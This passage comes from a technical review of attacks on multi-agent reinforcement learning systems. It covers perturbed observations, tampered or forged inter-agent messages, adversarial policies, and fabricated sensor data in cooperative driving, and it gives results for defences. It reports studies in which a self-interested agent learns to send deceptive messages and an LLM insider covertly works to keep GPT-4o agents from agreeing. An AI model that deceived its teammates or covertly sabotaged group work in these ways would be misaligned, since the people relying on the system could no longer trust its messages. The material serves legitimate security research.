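| HASAC-Lag | 543 / 26.9 | 502 / 46.9 | 547 / 42.2 | 574 / 46.7 | 552 / 46.8 | 586 / 50.1 |

The maximum-reward attack increased both reward and cost for all four methods. But when the attacker altered only one agent's observations, the same attack raised MAPPO-Lag's reward to 636 without causing any violations, so a higher reward did not always mean unsafe behaviour.

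Random noise increased MACPO's cost almost as much as the best attack did. The main advantage of the more sophisticated attacks against this team was that they did not lower its reward. MinMax's advantage over the two older attacks was also modest. In 7 of 24 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the additional cost included zero.

The theory behind MinMax also assumes a response that trained agents may not make. Zhu and colleagues prove that the other agents will counteract a small increase in cost if they choose their best response under an active safety limit, but trained agents follow fixed policies and can react only when their own observations change. With the reward critic, MinMax models the other agents' response as the one that lowers the reward most, which need not be the one that restores safety.

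Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much an attack in a single step can raise the expected cost:

2m²εLc × (p + γ/(1 − γ))

Here m is the number of agents attacked, ε is the largest permitted change to an observation, and L measures how sharply the policies respond to such changes. The constant c caps one agent's influence on the cost, p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step, and γ is the discount factor. Attacking three agents instead of one raises this limit ninefold, while tripling ε only triples it. With γ = 0.99, the last fraction is 99 and p is at most 1, so the risk of entering an unsafe state barely affects the limit.

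The measured costs grew more slowly than the limit allows. Under MinMax-C, MAPPO-Lag's cost rose about 2.6-fold, from 8.3 with one agent attacked to 21.4 with three. Larger changes to the observations did not always increase the cost. In a simulated running task, attacks guided by the reward critic caused the most violations, so the attacker's best target depends on the task.

The attacker in these experiments knows the full state, the agents' policies and their critics. MinMax also needs about 0.6 seconds of computation per step, which may be too slow for a robot that acts many times a second. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack on a single robot that works without internal access. The attacker uses recorded demonstrations to train its own models of the robot's policy, movements and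 safety limits, then uses those models to search for harmful observations. According to the same paper, total cost can understate the damage, because an attack that ends an episode early may lower the total even if violations become more frequent.

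## How do attacks on the messages between agents work?

An attacker can tamper with the messages that trained agents send each other, rather than the parameters they share during training. The false information causes the recipient's own policy to choose a bad action. Messages are part of the recipient's observation, so the gradient methods used to falsify sensor readings also work on them. But the attacker has to decide which messages to change and which agents should receive the changed versions.

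### How agents learn to communicate

Engineers can fix the content of messages in advance, for example by having each robot report its position. Agents can also learn what to send. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael et al., 2016) introduced RIAL, in which an agent keeps one set of Q-values for its movements and another for its possible messages. It usually picks the highest-valued option from each set. With five movements and four messages, its network needs nine outputs, instead of the 20 needed to give every combination its own output.

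The messages have no meaning at the start of training. Suppose robot 1 sends the symbol 2 whenever it is about to cross. This earns a reward only if robot 2 has learned to wait when it receives a 2, and until then robot 1 has no reason to keep sending it. To make learning easier, Foerster and colleagues also proposed DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning). In DIAL, agents send real numbers during training, so the recipient's error can flow back through the message to the sender and be used to improve the message. After training, the agents round each number to one of two symbols.

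CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016) presented in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, uses continuous messages throughout. Each agent j turns its observation into a list of numbers hⱼ. In each round of communication, it receives the average of the other agents' lists and updates its own:

cⱼ = Σ hₖ / (J − 1), summed over all the other agents k

hⱼ ← f(hⱼ, cⱼ)

Here J is the number of agents and f is a learned network. After the last round, each agent chooses its action from its final list. The 2020 survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* points out that a continuous channel turns the agents into a single large network. A white-box attacker can therefore compute harmful changes to a message with the same kind of gradient used to train the agents to communicate.

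Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested CommNet on up to ten cars at a simulated junction, where each car saw only the cells next to it. A run failed if any cars collided within 40 steps. With simple feedforward networks, 20.6% of runs failed without communication, 15.8% with discrete symbols and 2.2% with CommNet. When the cars saw nothing around them, 90% of runs still succeeded. Such cars depend entirely on messages and have no sensor reading that could contradict a false one.

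Averaging messages weakens the effect of a small change to one of them. With ten cars, changing one message moves the recipient's average by only a ninth as much. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found a similar effect in systems whose agents share the internal representations of their neural networks. A false message indistinguishable from a genuine one could severely degrade performance, but it did less harm as the number of honest agents grew. As with shared models, averaging gives no protection against an attacker that can send any numbers it likes.

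### Altering a message, forging one, and choosing who receives it

Besides altering or forging messages on the network, an attacker may hack the sender and change a message before it is sent. Encrypting the channel does not prevent this, as Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*.

Many studies let the attacker change a message only by a limited amount. Sun and colleagues consider this too narrow, since replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while greatly changing its numerical encoding. Their attacker can replace fewer than half of the messages a victim receives with any content, which means up to four of nine in a team of ten. A survey, *Robust and Efficient Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), describes another model, in which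 the attacker has a fixed probability of being able to replace each message. The survey also covers accidental faults, such as lost messages, random noise and messages that arrive mixed together.

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, study an attacker who has taken over a team member. The compromised agent moves exactly as it did before, but a separate policy produces a harmful message δ and blends it with the message m that the agent would have sent:

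m′ = (1 − ω)m + ωδ

where ω sets how much of the harmful message gets through. The attacker trains this policy by reinforcement learning. The policy earns more when the team earns less, minus a penalty that grows with the squared distance between m′ and m. The attacker doesn't need to see inside the other agents' networks. Sun and colleagues explain why message attacks can be hard to trace. An agent whose actions an attacker has changed performs visibly worse, whereas an agent whose messages an attacker has changed goes on behaving normally.

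A *broadcast attack* changes a message for everyone who receives it, while a *single-victim attack* changes what one agent receives. Which does more harm depends on the task. Suppose a scout tells two robots which of two doors to meet at, and they earn a reward whenever they meet. If the attacker changes the message for both, they meet at the wrong door and still earn the reward. If the attacker changes it for only one robot, they miss each other. But if the task is to collect a parcel from the correct door and either robot can carry it, only the broadcast attack prevents the collection.

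### Three ways to choose a harmful change

Standen and colleagues' 2026 experiments, published in May, use single-victim attacks that alter genuine messages. The attacker knows the victim's network and can intercept the messages. It uses projected gradient descent to look for a change that raises a chosen loss, and Standen and colleagues compare three losses. All three first turn the victim's Q-values into probabilities:

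p(a) = e^Q(a) / Σ e^Q(b), summed over all actions b

- The ordinary loss is −log p(best action). Raising it makes the victim's preferred action less likely, whatever replaces it.
- The maximum loss is log p(worst action). Raising it makes the action with the lowest Q-value more likely.
- The weighted loss is Σ w(a) log p(a). The weight w(a) is proportional to how far the action's Q-value lies below the best one, and the weights sum to 1.

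The printed formula for the maximum loss uses the largest difference between Q-values instead of the worst action's Q-value. This looks like a misprint, because the formula as printed would not make the worst action more likely.

Suppose a victim has three actions with Q-values of 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0. The last three columns show how much each loss rises per unit of increase in an action's Q-value, with the weights held fixed:

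| Action | Q-value | Cost of choosing it | Probability | Ordinary loss | Maximum loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0 | 52% | −0.48 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| B | 4.9 | 0.1 | 47% | 0.47 | −0.47 | −0.45 |
| C | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Under the ordinary loss, the attacker gains about 50 times as much from raising B as from raising C. The attack may therefore succeed by making the victim choose B, in which case the team loses almost nothing. Under the maximum loss, the attacker aims for C, which would make the team lose 4.0. But C is harder to induce because the attacker has to close a gap of 4.0 instead of 0.1, and if it falls short, the victim may still choose A.

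The weighted loss balances harm against the chance of success, but here it behaves almost exactly like the maximum loss because C has 98% of the weight. The two differ more when several actions are bad. With Q-values of 5.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, the last three actions have weights of 29%, 33% and 38%, so making any of them more likely counts toward the attack's objective.

An attacker using these losses does not need the training that Lin and colleagues' two-stage attack required. But the attacker relies on the victim's own Q-values to judge which actions are harmful, and those values can be wrong.

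### Which message, which agent and when

The gradient of the loss also shows where to attack. For each message, Standen and colleagues add up the absolute values of the gradient over all the numbers in the message. Suppose a victim receives three messages of two numbers each:

| Sender | Gradient for each number | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.3, −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Agent 2 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 |
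| Agent 3 | −0.6, 0.4 | 1.0 |

An attacker that can change two messages picks those from agents 3 and 1, for a total of 1.8. It does the same calculation for every other possible victim and attacks the agent with the highest total. It attacks only in time steps when that total exceeds a threshold, so a higher threshold means fewer attacks.

The choice of loss also affects the timing of the attack. For example, suppose a car can only stop or go, and stopping has a Q-value of 5.0, while going has 4.9 at one moment and 1.0 at another. The ordinary loss changes with the gap between the two Q-values at a rate equal to the probability of going, which is 0.48 at the first moment and 0.02 at the second. If the messages affect the Q-values equally at both moments, the attacker will prefer the first, when the choice hardly matters. For the maximum loss, the rate is the probability of stopping, which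 is 0.52 and then 0.98, so the attacker will prefer the second moment, when a mistake matters more.

### What the experiments found

Standen and colleagues used five simulated environments:

- In a navigation game, three agents had to find and reach a landmark.
- In two hunting games, three predators had to cooperate to catch six prey. One version allowed diagonal moves.
- In two traffic games, cars had to avoid collisions. The small version had one junction and up to five cars, and the large one had four junctions and up to 20 cars.

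The agents either shared their full observations or used RIAL with four possible messages. The attacker could move each altered message by a distance of at most 1. Standen and colleagues tested each combination with attacks in about 25%, 50% and 75% of time steps, for 30 scenarios in total. For comparison, they adapted six older timing rules, which use only the Q-values to choose when to attack and which victim. These older attacks picked messages at random and used the ordinary loss.

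The table shows the average reward of teams that shared their observations and were attacked in about 75% of steps. Lower rewards mean a stronger attack. The second column shows the result for whichever of the six older attacks worked best in each environment, which an attacker could not know in advance.

| Environment | No attack | Strongest older attack | Gradient method, maximum loss | Gradient method, weighted loss |
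|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Hunting | 42.4 | 32.7 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Hunting with diagonal moves | 35.6 | 19.8 | 19.4 | 17.1 |
| Small traffic game | −1.3 | −16.6 | −18.3 | −18.1 |
| Large traffic game | −28 | −261 | −178 | −190 |

The gradient method usually equals or slightly beats the best older attack. In the large traffic game, it did better than the older attacks in 50% of steps but clearly worse in 75% of steps. In the 50% case, the reward was −218 under the maximum loss, compared with −189 for the older attacks.

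The large traffic game also shows that changing a victim's action can do little harm. Attacks timed by an older rule, based on the ratio of the highest to the lowest Q-value, changed the victim's action in every attacked step, but the cars had only 0.17 collisions per episode, compared with 0.14 without an attack. Attacks timed for when the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values was large changed 96% of actions and caused 22 collisions per episode at the highest attack rate. Both attacks used the ordinary loss and random messages, so the difference in collisions came from when and whom they attacked.

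In the same game, the gradient method's effect depended on which loss it used. With attacks in half of the steps, the reward was −218 with the maximum loss but only −32 with the ordinary one. A car has two actions, so both losses favor the same wrong action. Most likely, the ordinary loss led the attacker to strike at moments when either action was safe.

The RIAL teams were much harder to harm. In the large traffic game, the gradient method changed at most 2% of the victims' actions, compared with 99% when agents shared observations. The gradient method still worked in the hunting game with diagonal moves, where the maximum loss lowered the reward from 35.5 to 29.7. Most older attacks left it at 35 or above. Part of RIAL's resistance may come from the limit on the size of changes to messages. Two of its messages are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 2 apart, so a change of at most 1 cannot turn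 one into the other. The RIAL teams may also have learned to rely less on messages. Standen and colleagues do not report how well these teams would play without any communication, so the results don't show that discrete messages are safer in general.

The full set of methods improved on earlier attacks in only half of the 30 scenarios. Ranking messages by gradient did at least about as well as choosing them at random in 29, but this count includes scenarios where neither choice had much effect. In the hunting game with diagonal moves and shared observations, ranking lowered the reward to 17.1 under the weighted loss, compared with 20.8 for random choice. In the other hunting game, ranking hardly helped under the ordinary loss, where the reward was 30.3 with ranking and 30.5 with random choice. Both new losses left the reward slightly above 30.3, so aiming for the worst action does not always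 make an attack stronger.

Some attacks helped the victims. In the navigation game with shared observations, attacks in 25% of steps raised the reward from 1.56 to as much as 2.04. Standen and colleagues conclude that their agents were less well trained than assumed. If the victim overrates its preferred action, forcing it to do something else may improve its play.

### Misleading messages without an outside attacker

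Agents can learn to mislead one another just because their rewards differ. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained cooperative teams that exchanged continuous messages with nearby agents. They then replaced one member with an agent that learned to maximise only its own reward, while the others' policies stayed fixed. That reward included no term for deceiving or harming the others.

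In the two coverage tasks, six agents earned rewards for entering cells that no agent had visited before. One of these tasks rewarded only cells in the right half of the map. In the path-planning task, 16 agents had to reach their own goals without two of them occupying the same cell. The table gives the average reward of the self-interested agent, followed by that of each other agent:

| Task | Fully cooperative team | Self-interested agent cannot send messages | It can send messages | After the others retrain |
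|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 each | 45.5 / 58.6 | 103.7 / 45.6 | 32.9 / 60.8 |
| Coverage of one half | 52.9 each | 27.6 / 47.5 | 90.9 / 34.8 | 10.4 / 50.8 |
| Path planning | 29.1 each | 17.8 / 28.0 | 37.7 / 8.9 | 5.6 / 27.1 |

Being able to send messages raised the self-interested agent's reward by 112% to 229%. The others lost far more than it gained. In path planning, it earned 8.6 points more than an average member of the cooperative team, while the other 15 agents together lost about 303 points.

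To interpret the messages, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct cooperative agents' observations from their messages. When they applied it to the self-interested agent's messages, it produced false information about the cells the agent had visited or about its goal. A bad reconstruction alone could mean that the agent encoded its messages differently. But they also examined the recipients' internal estimates of which cells the team had covered, and found that the messages had made those estimates wrong.

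The deception depended on competition. When Blumenkamp and Prorok put the self-interested agent in a separate half of the map, where it could not take rewards from the others, its ability to send messages made no difference to anyone's reward. The deception also depended on the other agents' policies staying fixed. Once those agents could retrain, they recovered most or nearly all of their losses, and the self-interested agent did worse than if it had never been able to send messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides together to future work, so it remains unclear whether the self-interested agent could have found new ways to mislead the others.

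This agent was also trained with access to the other agents' networks, which a real agent might not have. The training used that access to calculate how the agent's messages changed the others' action probabilities. Without it, the agent would have to discover useful lies by trial and error.

### An insider among language models

Teams of language models communicate in ordinary text, and an insider can try to stop them from agreeing. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*. Three honest agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had ten rounds to gather at the same whole number between 0 and 20, while a fourth agent secretly tried to keep them apart. In each round, every agent saw the others' positions and latest messages, then sent a short message and chose its next position. The researchers prompted each honest agent to be stubborn,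 suggestible or neutral.

Training an attacker directly against language models would require a very large number of model calls. Sun and colleagues therefore trained it on a model of its neighbours:

1. They recorded 1,000 games in which the insider chose its positions at random.
2. They trained a small network to predict each honest agent's next position from all the current positions and the agents' personalities.
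3. They trained the insider by deep Q-learning for five million steps against this network. The insider earned a reward for each round in which the honest agents disagreed and a penalty when they reached agreement.
4. They placed the trained insider among the real language models.

The prediction network was only moderately accurate. Depending on personality, it predicted the exact next position 53% to 62% of the time, and its average error ranged from about 0.7 to 1.6 positions. Sun and colleagues compared the trained insider with a language model that had simply received instructions to prevent agreement without revealing its aim. They ran 50 games for each of ten mixtures of personalities:

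| Fourth agent | Games that ended in agreement | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 95% | 4.32 |
| Insider with instructions only | 86% | 4.56 |
| Trained insider that knows the personalities | 83% | 4.91 |
| Trained insider that infers the personalities | 84% | 4.85 |

Either kind of insider made agreement less common overall, but the evidence that training helped the insider is weak. The honest agents agreed in 417 of 500 games against the trained insider that knew their personalities and in 430 of 500 against the one with only instructions. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about −2 to 7 percentage points if the games are treated as independent. The trained insider prevented agreement more often in five of the ten personality mixtures and less often in the other five. When two agents were stubborn and one was neutral, agreement was more common with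 either insider (92% and 96%) than with an honest fourth agent (82%).

In training, the insider learned only which position to choose, and the program inserted that number into a prepared sentence. It did not learn to argue, flatter or mislead in its own words. It also moved to the position it announced, so it influenced the others partly through legal moves, as a hostile player in a game might. The agents' personalities were easy to infer because the agents were prompted to be "EXTREMELY STUBBORN" or "EXTREMELY SUGGESTIBLE" and to sound that way.

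Some findings about numerical messages also apply here. An insider can use the normal channel without breaking into anything, and it can plan over several rounds by predicting how the others will react. Changing one agent's reply may also do no lasting harm, since the honest agents reached agreement in most games despite the insider.

The gradient attacks carry over much less directly to language models. Text has no equivalent of adding 0.1 to every number, because changing even one word replaces a discrete symbol. An outsider who can use a model only through its public interface also cannot compute gradients, so Standen and colleagues' method for ranking messages would need a substitute model. RIAL and CommNet agents have to learn a shared code, but language models can understand one another without joint training, so an insider can join a team of them without first learning how its members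 communicate. However, a person monitoring the conversation can also read the messages.

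## How do these attacks differ from perception-level attacks?

A perception-level attack changes one agent's sensor input so that its trained network misreads the scene. In many attacks on teams, the attacker uses the same technique but chooses the error for its effect on the other agents. Other attackers falsify messages or recorded rewards, or make legal moves that provoke a bad reaction. The type of attack determines what access the attacker needs and whether the harm continues after the attacker leaves.

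### Making an agent misread a frame

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an agent playing the Atari game Pong picks the right move for a frame. When the frame is changed too slightly to see, the agent picks another move and misses the ball. When the attacker can instead make large changes to a few pixels, the most harmful change adds a fake ball below the real one.

Attacks on an agent's input can be very sparse. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), the attacker sees only the agent's input and its action probabilities. In Breakout, changing 0.01% of the input, or about three of 28,224 numbers, significantly lowered the performance of all four policies tested. Against one of these policies, attacking 1% of the frames was enough.

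Much observation tampering in teams works the same way. The two-stage attack by Lin and colleagues differs mainly in that it first works out which wrong action would hurt the team most.

### Four ways to make two robots collide

Suppose the two delivery robots have learned that robot 1 goes first and robot 2 waits. An attacker who wants a collision has at least four options:

- It alters robot 2's camera image so that the crossing looks empty.
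- It alters robot 1's message so that robot 2 receives "the crossing is clear".
- It alters the recorded penalty for collisions before the robots learn.
- It drives a third robot in view of robot 2, using movements that robot 2's network handles badly.

The third option needs only one change to the payoff table. Going is already better than waiting when the other robot waits. If the attacker raises both robots' collision reward from −10 to 2.1, just above the 2 they get for waiting, going becomes dominant and both go every time. With 100 recorded collisions, the total change is 2 × 100 × 12.1 = 2,420.

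| | Camera image | Message | Recorded penalty | Misleading behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it enters | Robot 2's sensor input | The link between the robots, or the sender | The data that both robots learn from | The scene itself |
| When it acts | Execution | Execution | Training | Execution |
| What remains once the attacker leaves | The same policy as before | The same policy as before | A policy that causes collisions | The same policy, with the same weakness |
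| Access needed | Control of the input, and usually the network or a substitute | Control of the link or the sender | Permission to read and edit the record | A robot in the scene, and practice against the victim |
| What counts as a small change | A slight shift in every pixel, or a few altered pixels | A slight shift in a numerical message, or one replaced word | A small total change to the rewards, or few edited entries | No numerical measure, since every signal is true |
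| What a defender could notice | Conflict with other sensors or earlier frames | Conflict with robot 2's own sensors or other messages | Rewards that do not fit the recorded events, or collisions in tests | Odd movements, or unusual activity in robot 2's network |

Because the recorded states and actions are still true, a company that knows its own scoring rule could recompute the rewards and find that collisions should not receive a reward of 2.1. This check fails if the rewards come from human ratings or from a sensor whose readings nobody can reproduce.

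### Opponents that alter no signal

In many settings an attacker cannot directly alter the victim's input. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) give the example of a financial trader, who can place orders that appear in a rival's data feed but cannot change anyone else's orders. They asked whether an opponent could still make the victim misread its input through the opponent's own behaviour. An adversarial policy is an opponent's policy trained to do this to a particular victim.

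The victims were simulated two-legged and four-legged robots, trained for at least 680 million time steps by competing against earlier versions of their opponents. Their policies were then fixed, which made them part of the attacker's environment and left the attacker with an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The attacker needs to play against the victim but does not need access to its network's internals. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training.

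In one contest, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker never stands up. It falls into a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues then hid the blocker's position from the runner, with these results:

| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
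| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The runner does worse when it cannot see a normal blocker but becomes almost unbeatable when it cannot see the adversarial one, so the attack must work through what the runner sees. A blocker that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the attack's success.

The attack was weaker when the attacker had less freedom. In a sumo contest, where falling over loses the match, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62% and 45% of matches, less than normal opponents did. The attacker did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the victim there observes only 15 numbers about its opponent's joints, compared with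 24 in the first contest. The two kinds of robot also differ in stability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

*SUB-PLAY* (2024) traces these weaknesses to self-play, which can leave a policy short of a Nash equilibrium and so open to exploitation. It also cites adversarial policies that beat strong Go programs more than 77% of the time but lost to ordinary amateurs. An adversarial policy therefore wins more by exploiting a specific opponent than by playing well in general. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to neutral agents in open systems with many participants, and reports effective attacks in a driving simulator.

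### One misleading member of a team

An adversarial policy attacking a cooperative team has to mislead several agents that also influence one another. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) train one team member to do this in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*. Their method, AMI, is named after a social psychology theory of how a minority can sway a majority.

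Li and colleagues start from mutual information, a standard measure of how much one agent's action reveals about another's:

I(a; b) = H(b) − H(b | a)

Here a is the attacker's action, b is a victim's next action, and H is the uncertainty about b, given the state and the victims' current actions. The measure is symmetric, so an attacker can score well by choosing actions that match what the victim was about to do anyway, without changing the victim's behaviour. Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term.

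The first term alone is largest when the victim's next action is completely unpredictable. Random actions are often fairly harmless, so Li and colleagues replace randomness with a specific target for each victim. For discrete actions, the attacker's influence on one victim becomes

−Σ |p(b) − 1(b = target)|, summed over the victim's possible actions b

where p(b) is the predicted probability of b, averaged over the actions the attacker might take, and 1(b = target) is 1 for the target action and 0 for the rest.

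Suppose the target is for robot 2 to go. A prediction network estimates that robot 2 will go with probability 0.9 if the attacker's robot stops and 0.5 if it creeps forward. If the attacker's robot does each half the time, the average is 0.7 and the score is −(0.3 + 0.3) = −0.6. If it always stops, the score rises to −0.2. Mutual information would reverse this ranking, with about 0.15 bits for the mixture and 0 for always stopping, because an action that never varies carries no information.

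The new score no longer measures influence in a strict sense, since a victim that would have gone anyway scores just as well. It still works as a training signal, because the attacker can raise it only by changing what the victim is likely to do. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker plays with the team, whose policies stay fixed.
2. A network learns to predict each victim's next action from the state and everyone's current actions.
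3. A second learning agent, the "targeted adversarial oracle", picks a target action for each victim. It sees the full state and earns the attacker's reward, so it learns which combinations of mistakes do the most harm and are within the attacker's reach.
4. The attacker learns to maximise its own reward plus λ times its total influence on the victims, where λ sets the balance.

After training, the attacker acts using only its own observations. Li and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker does not know the victims' networks or rewards and cannot alter their observations. The attacker also cannot choose which team member to control. But during training it needs the full state and a simulator in which it can play with the real team's policies, which would be hard for an outsider to get.

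Li and colleagues tested AMI on six StarCraft tasks and six tasks in which several agents jointly control a simulated robot's joints, and it beat four other methods in 10 of the 12. In a StarCraft battle with ten agents, the attacker split its team-mates into groups that arrived at different times and fired at different enemies. Both parts of the method contributed in the two tasks where they were tested separately. In one of these, restoring the dropped term made the attack worse than the plain method of Gleave and colleagues. As in the earlier StarCraft experiments, some of the damage may come simply from the team losing a fighter.

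The robot experiment used ten small wheeled e-puck2 robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. One was the attacker, which earned more reward the further apart the robots stayed. Each method ran ten times on the real robots. AMI scored 5.43 points more than the best alternative on average, and its advantage over every alternative was statistically significant. Under the other attacks, the attacker wandered off while the rest gathered as usual, but under AMI one victim joined the attacker instead of the group.

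Li and colleagues describe this as the first successful attack on a real robot swarm. It shows that an attack learned in simulation can work on physical robots, but the harm was modest, since most victims still gathered.

### When a message becomes part of what a car sees

Perception and message attacks overlap when vehicles share sensor data. A car behind a lorry can detect a hidden pedestrian if another car sends its laser scanner (LiDAR) measurements. Cars can share raw measurements, a list of detected objects, or *features*, the intermediate numbers a neural network computes from the measurements. When cars share features, the recipient combines them with its own before detecting objects, so a false message directly corrupts its perception.

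Tu and colleagues tested this on LiDAR recordings from real roads, from which they simulated the views of additional cars. The attacker could change each feature by at most 0.1. Random changes of that size had no effect on detection. The table shows the detection score, out of 100, when attackers instead computed the changes from the victim's network and coordinated them:

| Cars, including attackers | No attack | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
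|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | – | – |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 54.5 | 35.1 |

Tampering with messages is harder than tampering with camera images when the attacker does not know the victim's network. A substitute network for an image attack reads the same pixels as the victim, but messages carry features, and two networks trained for the same job may encode a scene in entirely different features. With two cars, changes computed on an ordinary substitute lowered the score only from 82.2 to 81.3. The score fell to 72.5 when Tu and colleagues used intercepted messages to train the substitute to produce features similar to the victim's.

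Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, argue that Tu and colleagues' attack is unrealistic because it uses data from the frame it attacks, which a real attacker would receive too late. In their reproduction, the attack also added about 56 false objects to each frame. Their own attacker uses the previous frame to prepare each change and aims to add or hide one object at a chosen place. It succeeded in 86% to 99% of simulated cases when vehicles shared measurements or features. The standard for success was lenient, since a false object counted if it overlapped the chosen place at all.

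They also recorded data from three real cars at Mcity, a test track built like a small town, and applied the attacks to the recordings, so no car was under attack while it drove. In one scene, a false vehicle appeared in 76% of frames, and the driving software Baidu Apollo stopped to let it pass. In another, the attack hid an approaching vehicle until it was too late, and Apollo reported a collision.

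*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies changes that are harder to notice. The attacker shifts the apparent position of a real, nearby car by up to half a metre per frame. The victim's tracking software follows the shifted positions, and its prediction software predicts that the car is moving into the victim's lane. A tracking error of about 1.4 metres grows into a prediction error of 3 to 5 metres, and the victim brakes unnecessarily.

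The paper's abstract reports safety-critical behaviour in up to 50% of scenarios. That figure comes from simulated data, where the predicted distance fell below 3 metres in 19% to 50% of cases, depending on the network and the attacker's knowledge. On recordings from real vehicles, the predicted distance fell below 3 metres in only 7% to 11% of about 45 cases. In a driving simulator that let the victim react, the attack caused needless braking in 9 of 12 cases. When the attacker instead made an approaching car seem to move away, the collision risk rose in 4 of 10 cases.

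*GLST* (2026) points to another risk in systems that save bandwidth by sending only the features most relevant to detection. An attacker can focus its changes on those features because the recipient is most likely to use them.

### Are attacks on learning signals worse?

Attacks that interfere with training might seem worse than attacks on trained agents, because their effects can continue after the attacker stops. At the crossing, an attacker who falsifies images or messages has to act every time it wants a collision, but one who edits the penalty in the training record only has to act once to affect every robot trained on it.

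This argument is sound for policies that stay fixed after training. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems usually test a policy and then freeze it, which would also make the damage permanent. If the robots keep learning from true rewards, the damage may not last. For example, if a robot expects 2.1 from going and then has a real collision, it receives a reward of −10. With a learning rate of α = 0.5 and no further rewards after the crash, it lowers its estimate to 2.1 + 0.5 × (−10 − 2.1) = −3.95 and will then prefer to wait.

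False rewards have longer-lasting effects when they make a good action look bad. If the recorded reward for going were −5 even at a free crossing, the robot would wait and receive the true reward for waiting, which is 0. Unless it sometimes explored, it would never learn that the true reward for going is 5. These conclusions follow from the learning rule. The experiments on perception and adversarial policies did not measure how long the effects of either kind of attack last.

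Damage that lasts longer also gives defenders more time to find it, and a robot that always collides will probably fail its first test. But a policy that an attacker will later deceive through its camera passes every ordinary test, as does a backdoored policy. Defenders are not always safe once an attack during execution stops, because the weakness that an adversarial policy exploits remains in a frozen network, and anyone who can practise against a copy of the network may find it again.

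The difference in access can matter more than the difference in duration. Editing a training record requires access to the developer's data before training, while misleading a robot on the street may require only another robot and a good simulator. Attacks during execution are probably the greater danger for a company that guards its data well but sends robots into public places, though tampering with training data may be the greater danger for one that trains on data from strangers. Immediate harm is not enough to rank the two, since false observations and backdoors each reduced StarCraft teams to winning no games.

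### Which perception defences carry over

Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on attacked inputs, also works well against attacks on shared features. With two cars, it raised Tu and colleagues' score under attack from 7.6 to 83.4. However, the training has to include enough attackers. With four cars, a network trained against one attacker scored 90.0 against one but 75.3 against three, while a network trained against three scored 88.5 against three.

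Adversarial training works less well against adversarial policies than against perception attacks. Training the runner further against one adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%, but Gleave and colleagues then trained new blockers that won at least as often as the first had originally. The new blockers lay down and tripped the runner, so the training had at least forced them to make physical contact. Even against ordinary perception attacks, the defence may replace one weakness with another. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) found that adversarial training left Atari agents more sensitive to broad, gradual changes across the image.

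Adversarial training cannot correct false rewards, because it uses them to determine which actions are right. A robot trained with the altered collision penalty would learn to collide reliably, even when its camera image was noisy.

Defences that limit the effect of small changes have a similar gap. A guarantee that pixel changes below some size cannot alter an action does not cover an opponent who changes no pixels, or a message that an attacker has replaced entirely.

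Comparing sources can also detect attacks on shared perception if an honest car can see the same place. In the defence by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, each car shares a map of free and occupied space, and the recipient checks for objects detected in free space and occupied space where no object was detected. This caught 81% to 84% of their attacks on shared measurements and features, but only 5% to 13% of later attacks that shift a car's apparent position by half a metre, because the true and false positions mostly overlap. A check by Zhang, Zhang and Mao that examines the features around each nearby car caught 58% to 84% of these later attacks in simulated data and about half in real recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Such checks often depend on the recipient's own sensors being trustworthy. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) drops this assumption.

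Checking whether LiDAR data obeys the laws of physics works poorly against these attacks, because an attacker who sends data can simulate the physics. Encryption and authentication protect messages and records from outsiders but not from a legitimate participant, and they don't stop a robot from misleading others by how it moves.

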